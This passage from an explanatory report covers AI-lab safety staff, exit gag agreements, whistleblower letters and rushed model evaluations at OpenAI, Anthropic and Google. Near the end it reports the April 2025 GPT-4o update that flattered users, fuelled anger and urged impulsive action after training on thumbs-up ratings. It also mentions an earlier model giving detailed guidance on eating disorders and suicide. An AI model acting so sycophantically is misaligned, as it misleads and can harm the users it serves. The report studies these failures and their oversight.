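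Hubinger and Marks each endorsed only part of what Coxon had written. Hubinger confirmed that the fear is sincere, but he described a company that is trying its best, which doesn't clearly match the irresponsible one in Coxon's first post. Marks agreed that developers continue partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise win, and added commercial incentives, which Coxon had not mentioned. He said he stays at Anthropic because he hopes his work will make the worst outcomes less likely. According to paddo, Fortune reported that Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", which is a wider endorsement than Hubinger or Marks gave in his own post.

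Agreement from serving employees is harder to dismiss than another resignation. People can call a former employee bitter, out of date or loyal to a new employer, but Hubinger and Marks were still doing the work and answering to their managers. They also know things that Coxon did not. Hubinger's own job concerns whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, a question that Coxon, who trained models, could only answer second-hand.

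The replies came at an awkward time for Anthropic. Nolan reported that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and was reportedly aiming for mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The investor Azeem Azhar responded that if Anthropic was being honest, the risk had better appear in its filing, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*.

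Even so, the two men may have risked less than it seems. According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CNN interview on 13 September that he mostly agreed with Coxon, so an employee who says that AI might kill everyone is not defying him. Hubinger's admission that there was no adequate plan probably took more courage, and it is more informative than his percentage.

Their agreement also doesn't prove that the fear is justified. Colleagues who talk every day tend to share opinions, so the fact that three people at Anthropic expect disaster is much better evidence of what people there believe than of what AI will do. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. Nolan noted that the figure rose to 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing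 control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is therefore not eccentric, though The Next Web pointed out that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero.

Marks's remark about staff who want to slow down comes closest to alleging exclusion, since it suggests that many employees disagree with what their companies are doing. But he does not describe anyone recommending a pause and being overruled. If the most senior people are the most worried, as he writes, the disagreement is also not simply between worried researchers and unconcerned executives.

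### How the companies responded

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic later told CBS that its safeguards were among the strongest of any AI company's. OpenAI gave three outlets no comment, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and two of its safety staff posted in a personal capacity that they also thought the companies should slow down.

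Amodei gave a fuller answer in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before his CNN interview. He shared Coxon's concern about AI that improves itself, "including at Anthropic", but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo concluded that Amodei had accepted the problem but proposed the opposite response, and that his agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That judgement now looks too harsh, given the pause in releases that Amodei announced in November. But Coxon had asked for more than a pause in releases, which still allows a company to improve its models internally.

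### Sharma and other departures from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic seven months before Coxon, had worked directly on safety. He posted his resignation letter on 9 February 2026, having led the company's Safeguards Research Team since its launch the year before, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning*. His work included research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter their users, and defences against people who might use AI to make biological weapons.

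In the letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from a whole series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He said he had often seen how hard people find it to act on their values, in himself, in wider society and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

As the head of a safeguards team, Sharma was well placed to know whether Anthropic listens to such teams, but in this passage, which the press quoted most, he mentions no launch, budget or meeting. He also counts himself among the people under pressure. That sounds more as if he took part in difficult compromises than learned of them afterwards, though his wording is too general to be sure.

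Journalists supplied details that Sharma had left out. The Decoder took him to be suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, and mentioned his departure alongside the company's acceptance of money from authoritarian regimes and its work with the US Department of Defense. Sharma may have had pressures like these in mind, but the examples came from The Decoder. Anthropic had not responded to Gizmodo by the time the site published its report on his departure.

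Other people left Anthropic around the same time without apparent protest. VKTR listed Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, who both said they were leaving to "start something new", and Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher who became OpenAI's head of preparedness. Announcing the move, Scandinaro wrote that AI brought risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was not much time to address them. Leike had gone from OpenAI to Anthropic with similar worries two years earlier. A safety researcher's change of employer is therefore poor evidence about either company unless the researcher explains it.

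Coverage of Coxon mentions former Google employees only briefly. Axios said that other researchers, "particularly from Google", had resigned over safety after years of work, but it did not name them or mention any complaint about being left out of decisions.

### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

In the month that Sharma left, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause under certain conditions whether or not its competitors did. The Next Web described this as part of a gap between the company's warnings and its conduct. Excluding safety staff from a decision like this would matter a great deal, because a company that has promised to pause must stop work if their findings meet the conditions, but can otherwise treat those findings as advice.

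The people who spoke out in 2026 did not say whether Anthropic consulted its safety staff about the change. Coxon joined months later, Sharma's often-quoted lines about values do not refer to the policy, and Hubinger and Marks were writing about the state of alignment research. If the company did consult its safety staff, some may have supported the change. Coxon attributes to Anthropic the reasoning that a responsible company has to stay in the race because the others are worse, and anyone who accepts this also has grounds to think that pausing alone would do harm. In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, Coxon said that people at the companies would love an international body to let them proceed at a reasonable pace, but felt compelled to race because they did not trust those around them.

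### How the complaints differ from those at OpenAI

When Leike and Campbell left OpenAI, they complained that their work had lost resources or a place in the company. Coxon and Sharma made no such complaint about Anthropic. This may mean that Anthropic treats its safety teams better, but two statements are weak evidence, and Coxon worked on pretraining, which competes with safety teams for chips, so he was unlikely to notice if those teams were short of them.

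The complaint that recurs at both companies is about speed. Adler had described the same race after leaving OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when people more senior than Coxon had said something similar. Coxon's first post nevertheless had 169 million views by 13 September, while Leike's resignation had reached about 6 million and Sharma's about 1 million, according to paddo. Many more people therefore saw Coxon's warning about the race than Leike's claim that his team had run short of compute, although only Leike's concerns exclusion.

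## Open letters by employees and the agreements that kept staff silent

Almost all the complaints described so far date from May 2024 or later. Before then, most people who left OpenAI risked a great deal of money by criticising it, because the company asked them to sign an exit agreement that banned them from criticising it for life. When Leike and Sutskever resigned, Kelsey Piper of Vox investigated why former employees would not explain what was going on, and found the answer in these agreements. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the main passages of her two reports.

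### How the exit agreements worked

Most technology companies ask staff to keep secrets. A former employee bound only by confidentiality can still use public information to argue that the company is reckless, but a non-disparagement agreement forbids that too. People who signed OpenAI's version promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about the company to anyone, according to the clauses reproduced in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post that tried to identify signers. They also promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", so they could not explain their silence, and they accepted liability for all damages to OpenAI from a breach.

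Departing employees were under pressure to sign because much of their pay at OpenAI was equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. OpenAI told them that they could lose even vested equity, often worth millions of dollars, if they refused. A California employment lawyer told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

Piper found two cases in which the offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One man declined the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then changed its threat and told him it could stop him from selling his shares. This was nearly as bad, since the shares did not trade on a stock exchange and would have been of little use to him if he could never sell them.

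Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he estimated that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had accepted on joining, so refusing preserved his right to give opinions but not to reveal secrets. This may be why he has said much more about his loss of trust in OpenAI's leaders than about particular decisions.

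*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed the agreement, based on an incomplete list of former staff rather than the contracts themselves. Krueger and Hubinger were among the few known to have refused the agreement or never received it. The list also included people who had gone on to evaluate or regulate AI, such as Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the post exaggerated one clause, which he read as a ban on stealing OpenAI's business relationships rather than on anything that might harm its business.

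Beth Barnes, who had signed and by then led research at METR, replied to the post that she did not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed that the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, confidentiality discouraged people more, because it covers anything they observed inside a company. She also mentioned that companies can punish critics informally, for example by making life harder for their colleagues, and that researchers want to remain neutral experts. If she is right, former staff released from non-disparagement agreements can say that they distrust a company but still cannot describe what they saw there that led to the distrust.

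### OpenAI's apology

Altman apologised on X on 18 May 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman, the strategy chief Jason Kwon and a former head of personnel had signed provisions for taking back equity, and that the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the restrictive agreement itself. Altman's signature was on an incorporation document from April 2023. It shows that he had the chance to know about the provision, but he could have signed without studying every clause.

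Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had since joined Anthropic, later wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the practice (Fortune, 2025). He made the accusation in a declaration accompanying a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge refused to accept the brief because its factual claims did not help with the legal questions then before the court, and so never ruled on whether Markov was right.

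After executives faced questions at a staff meeting, OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May. It promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and not to enforce the non-disparagement terms, according to NBC Los Angeles. Under the first promise Kokotajlo should have kept his shares, though he could not have known this when he refused to sign. The non-disparagement terms still applied where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the former employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

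OpenAI told some recipients of the letters that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, but it released others from only two of its provisions. One person in the second group noticed that he still could not acknowledge that the agreement had existed, and he spoke about it only after asking the personnel department for permission. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether someone who said nothing in the summer of 2024 was content, cautious or still bound by the agreement.

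### The complaint to the securities regulator

American rules also forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible violations to the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. On 1 July they wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, asking for an investigation. They had supplied supporting documents, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). Their lawyers, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, made the matter public on 13 July with a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), which claimed that the contracts blocked staff from taking safety concerns to federal regulators.

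This charge is more serious than the one about public criticism, because a regulator can receive confidential details that a former employee may not publish. A contract that blocks reports to the regulator therefore removes the best outlet for a specific complaint. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), who had obtained a copy of the letter, asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, along with how OpenAI had answered each request. The last question implies that employees thought they needed permission.

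OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its departure process. A lawyer for the whistleblowers said the SEC had responded to them, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. The word "illegal" in the press release is therefore the lawyers' conclusion. OpenAI had admitted to the non-disparagement terms but did not concede that it had stopped anyone from going to a regulator.

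### What the Right to Warn signatories wrote

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

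The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do, how well their protections work and how likely various harms are. They wrote that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. In their view, employees are therefore among the few people who can hold a company to account, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal.

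The signatories described a gap in knowledge between companies and the public. Their argument depends on employees knowing what goes on inside the companies, since staff who had been told nothing would have little to warn about. Readers often take the letter as evidence that OpenAI ignored or sidelined its safety staff. The signatories may have believed that, but they did not write it, and they named no launch, partnership or budget from which anyone had been excluded.

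More pointed charges came in interviews around the same time. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quoted the remark and discussed how few specific allegations the group had made. One of these was Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without prior review by the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft first disputed this, but acknowledged it after The New York Times published its article.

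The letter's origins also suggest that speech was the main grievance. Saunders told Business Insider that the four requests grew out of the non-disclosure agreements and the firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about the company's poor security and later dismissed him for leaking information that he did not consider confidential. If that is accurate, he was able to tell the board what he thought, and his complaint is about how OpenAI treated him afterward.

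OpenAI defended its safety record, and in August it responded to Kokotajlo's count of departures in much the same words. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME.

### The four requests by late 2026

The signatories' first request was that companies not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. This request has largely been met. OpenAI had already conceded it 12 days before the letter was published, except for the mutual agreements. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic ruled out non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

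The signatories' second request was for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and Anthropic's reporting channels provide part of this. California's SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047 that took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an internal channel through which covered staff can report anonymously. Developers must also send monthly updates to the person who reported and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, so a board cannot easily claim it was unaware of them. But SB 53 does not create the independent organisation the signatories wanted, and employees still have to trust the company's assurance that their reports are anonymous.

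The third request was for companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff speak to the public, the board, regulators or the independent body, provided they protected trade secrets. SB 53 protects some of this speech by forbidding retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team would usually qualify, but Coxon, who trained models, might not have.

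SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. This matters for staff who are left out of decisions, because a company that skips a review promised in its framework may now be breaking the law, and a safety employee who reports the omission has legal protection. The requirement helps much less when the chief executive has heard an employee's advice and rejected it, since the frameworks generally allow that.

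At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, according to MeriTalk. It would protect people who take warnings about AI to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written to the chair of the responsible committee in support of the bill. As of June 2026, the bill's latest recorded action was its referral to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

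The evidence on culture itself is mixed. Hubinger and Marks were able to back much of Coxon's criticism in public, but it is unclear whether the three employees OpenAI parted ways with in October 2026 had shared information about safety.

The fourth and most far-reaching request was that companies not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should not reveal more than necessary. The company policies described earlier do not offer this protection, and SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers but not to newspapers.

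European law comes closest to what the signatories asked for. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the EU AI Act. The directive protects people who go public if they have already reported a breach to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. This is close to the fourth request, but the directive covers only breaches of the law, and the signatories were worried about risks that no law yet covered. It is also of limited use to the many safety researchers who work in San Francisco or London.

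### The two large letters

Far more people have signed letters that did not challenge their chief executives. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter to the directors threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. The employees also complained that the board had made allegations against Altman without giving specific facts in writing. In that narrow sense, they did say that information had been withheld from them, though by the directors rather than by management.

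It is hard to know how many of the employees who signed the demand for Altman's return meant it. Press reports that December described longtime employees calling colleagues late on a Sunday night to urge them to sign, and some staff said they had felt pressured. Employees were also expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Aschenbrenner refused to sign, while Sutskever signed even though he had voted to remove Altman. Any former employee who had signed the exit agreement and wanted to defend the board's decision had to consider the possible consequences of criticising Altman.

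Staff from across the industry signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work.

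The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and people with different views could sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, collects comments that show the range. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown, while his colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, accused the signatories of understating the danger. Thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile because a blunter text would have attracted fewer people. He is probably right about the numbers, but the vagueness also makes it harder to tell what each signatory believes.

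Management also supported the letter. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who signed were therefore agreeing with management, so the letter isn't evidence that management had shut staff out of a decision.

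The signatories were also a small share of each company's workforce. A count from the first evening, which thezvi reproduced, put them at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and are approximate. They also include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of safety staff who signed could be far higher. The others did not necessarily disagree with the letter, since some may not have seen it or may have disliked the idea of government involvement.

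In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws responded in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the companies to immediately agree on a pacing framework among themselves. The employees had asked the government to act because competition made it hard for companies to move first, but the lawmakers left much of the task to the companies.

How much a signature reveals about someone's relations with management depends on the risk of signing. In November 2023 the risk lay in refusing, and nearly everyone signed. In July 2026 current employees could sign openly with their employer's approval. The 13 people behind the Right to Warn letter had no such approval, and every current OpenAI employee among them stayed anonymous, which is good evidence that they feared the consequences of speaking. Those employees wrote nothing about whether they had any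 say in OpenAI's decisions.

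## Press reports on product launches

Employees have told reporters far more about particular launches than they wrote in open letters or farewell posts. Most asked for anonymity, so readers learn how many people spoke and roughly where they worked, but seldom what each was able to see. The company's reply is especially useful in these cases, because the company often concedes the facts and disputes only how to interpret them.

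### Google's Bard, March 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leadership declared a "code red" and hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former workers and read internal documents for an investigation that also appeared in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The New York Times used accounts from 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft, and documents from both companies, for a report that also appeared in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Some people may have spoken to both news organizations, so the two reports may have fewer than 33 separate sources.

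Press reports agree that in March 2023, members of Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checks products against the company's AI principles, said in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready, and that Jen Gennai, who led the group, overruled them. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that two reviewers had recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

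Gennai told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. She also said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

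Her replies confirm that the reviewers submitted an evaluation and that she altered it, but she disputes that her changes made the risks look smaller. She does not say in these statements that the senior leaders saw the recommendation to block Bard, and they may well not have, since she thought reviewers should not make one. The reviewers were overruled by their own manager, and the people who approved the launch may not have known that anyone wanted to stop it. That is worse than the usual case, in which an executive reads the advice before rejecting it.

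The Times also reviewed a recording in which Gennai told her staff about a meeting with Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer. She said Walker told research and safety executives that releasing AI was the company's priority, asked for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards. The recording is stronger evidence of the pressure on reviewers than people's recollections of the mood at the company. According to Bloomberg, Gennai had told her group in December that a score of 80 or 85 per cent on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch, though child safety still required 100.

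Bloomberg's most quoted details come from ordinary employees whom Google had asked to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar", and another reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed a February message asking the company not to launch. These comments show that many people inside Google knew about Bard's faults, but most of them had no part in the safety review. Other employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

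Timing may also have weakened the reviewers' position, because Google had already promised Bard to the public by the time they recommended holding it back. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* reports that Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing chatbot. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, later testified in the American antitrust case against the company that one could not conclude it had rushed Bard out because of Microsoft. She said Google had been hesitant because the technology makes mistakes. Search Engine Land did not believe her, and the dates give some reason to doubt her, but her testimony was about the company's motive and does not contradict the account of the altered evaluation.

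Three people involved told the Times that ethics experts working on Microsoft's Bing chatbot could not get answers about what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts across the company had worked on Bing and that key people had access to the training data. Both statements can be true. The ethics experts knew about the launch and helped prepare it, so they were "not told" only about one part of the product they were supposed to assess.

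### GPT-4o, May 2024

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for safety. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was its first big chance to apply the original version of its Preparedness Framework. That summer, The Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders.

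Three people told The Post that testers had compressed the evaluations of GPT-4o into a single week despite complaints from employees. They spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. OpenAI had also invited staff to a party celebrating the model before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so their complaint was about how OpenAI treated its new procedure, not about a known danger being ignored.

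A fourth anonymous source, a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week and acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough. He had anticipated the problem and spoken in April to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the evaluations, the team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the model was ready.

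Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, denied that the company had cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and that it would allow more time in future. Nobody from the company denied that the tests took a week or that this was tight, and the representative said that the team had afterwards resolved not to do it again. The three critics' account of the timetable is therefore about as well established as an anonymous report can be, but their judgement that the process failed is a matter of opinion.

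The party became the best-known detail, but it is rather weak evidence, because OpenAI had a fallback version ready and would have had something to launch and celebrate whatever the tests found. The fallback plan is better evidence of how the company weighed safety against speed. It gave the testers some influence, since a bad result could change which version reached the public, but they could not change the launch date. The plan also depended on people noticing a bad result quickly, and the representative had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the panel that advises leadership on launches, that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

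Of the four forms of exclusion, this case is closest to being told too late. It is unusual because the preparedness team realised in April that the time for testing would be tight and could plan for it, but the model arrived late.

The Post also quoted Saunders, who had said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. His account is more credible because he is named, but he had resigned in February and could not have seen the GPT-4o tests. If he is right, the company had also rushed safety work before May.

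### From months to days

Held's promise of more time looked doubtful within a year. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave to testing its newest models. Eight people, all staff or outside testers, told the newspaper they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing, whereas some testers of the new o3 model had less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

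The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two more technical complaints from the same report. One concerned fine-tuning, or giving a model extra training on a dangerous task to see how harmful it could become in the wrong hands. OpenAI had committed to such tests, which need custom data and outside experts, but the Financial Times found that it had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini partly supports this finding, since it gave a fine-tuning result on a biology task for GPT-4o and none for any newer model.

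The second complaint was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that it then continued to develop. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. It defended the shorter timetable by saying that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

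OpenAI's answer about automation is reasonable but incomplete. Software can do in an afternoon what once took human testers a month, so a shorter test is not always worse. The comparison with GPT-4 may also be unfair, since six months was a long time even then. But automation does not explain why outside testers, who had their own work to do, got so little time with o3, or why newer models did not get the fine-tuning tests.

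METR, which tests models for OpenAI and others, gave a more useful comparison because it spoke under its own name about two consecutive models it had tested itself. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR wrote that it had "relatively little time" with o3, and less than it had had with OpenAI's earlier flagship, o1. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* adds that METR used only basic agent frameworks, the software that lets a model carry out tasks. METR depends on OpenAI for early access, which gave it some reason not to complain, so even its mild criticism is stronger evidence than another angry account from an unnamed tester.

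The sources blamed OpenAI's testing schedule on competition with Meta, Google and xAI. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published five days after the Financial Times article, gives this explanation some support. In it, the company said it might release a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Some safety experts praised OpenAI for publishing the update at all.

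The testers knew which models were coming but complained of too little time and too few resources, so this case belongs under denial of resources. Some of the eight were outsiders, however, who would have seen their own share of the testing but perhaps little of what OpenAI's staff had done before they arrived.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Later that month, an OpenAI update showed how much late changes to a model can matter. On 25 April 2025 the company finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, by then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and soon published a long post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

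OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly with reward signals, which are scores that push the model towards better answers. According to the post-mortem, the company added a signal for this update based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when the company tested it separately.

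In the reviews that followed, automated evaluations of the model's abilities and personality generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Experienced model designers talked to the new version, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it.

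OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few testers' subjective doubts, and it chose to launch. A week later the company wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," and said the testers had noticed something its other measures missed. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving more weight to automated tests and user trials than to people who had talked to the model.

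An admission of this kind is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation, because OpenAI has the test results and knows who raised doubts and when. It also had good reason not to mention the testers. Users could see the flattery themselves, but outsiders couldn't see what the testers had said before the launch, and a company rarely volunteers that it launched a product despite its own experts' unease. An anonymous employee may be just as truthful, but readers don't know that person's job or grievances and must rely on the reporter's judgement.

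A company still decides how much to admit in a post-mortem. OpenAI says in its own that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. For this New York Times reconstruction, they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval.

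The update's internal name was HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers in trials and were more likely to come back daily, which the product team tracked closely. A team called Model Behavior, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. A member said the team had reported that HH felt off because the chatbot was too eager to prolong conversations and praised people extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The reporters concluded that the company had given performance metrics more weight than the vibe check.

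The two versions are hard to reconcile fully. The team may have discussed flattery among themselves without writing the word in their test results, or OpenAI's post may understate how clear the warning was. Which is true somewhat affects how one judges the decision, since it is easier to forgive a manager for dismissing a vague feeling than a diagnosis. Neither account names the person who made the decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists the approval process and who was accountable for it among the questions OpenAI had yet to answer.

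By its own account, OpenAI overruled the testers. Whether they count as safety staff is less certain, since their job was to judge the chatbot's manner, which the company did not then treat as a safety matter. OpenAI's safety specialists were researching emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. Nobody had asked them to test HH for emotional reliance, so they were in no position to object to it on those grounds.

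OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block future launches, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. Press reports give some reason to doubt how firmly it would keep this promise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in place of HH was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged, and that the company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. Employees with access to the message said it linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

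### The dispute over sexual content

OpenAI's researchers had argued about erotic chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company's technology powered Replika, an app for creating artificial friends. Sexual conversations were common on the app, and some users became distressed when it began charging for erotic messages. Krueger tested how OpenAI's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought it risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues thought adults should be able to do as they liked, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content, so the worried researchers seem to have got their way, at least for a time.

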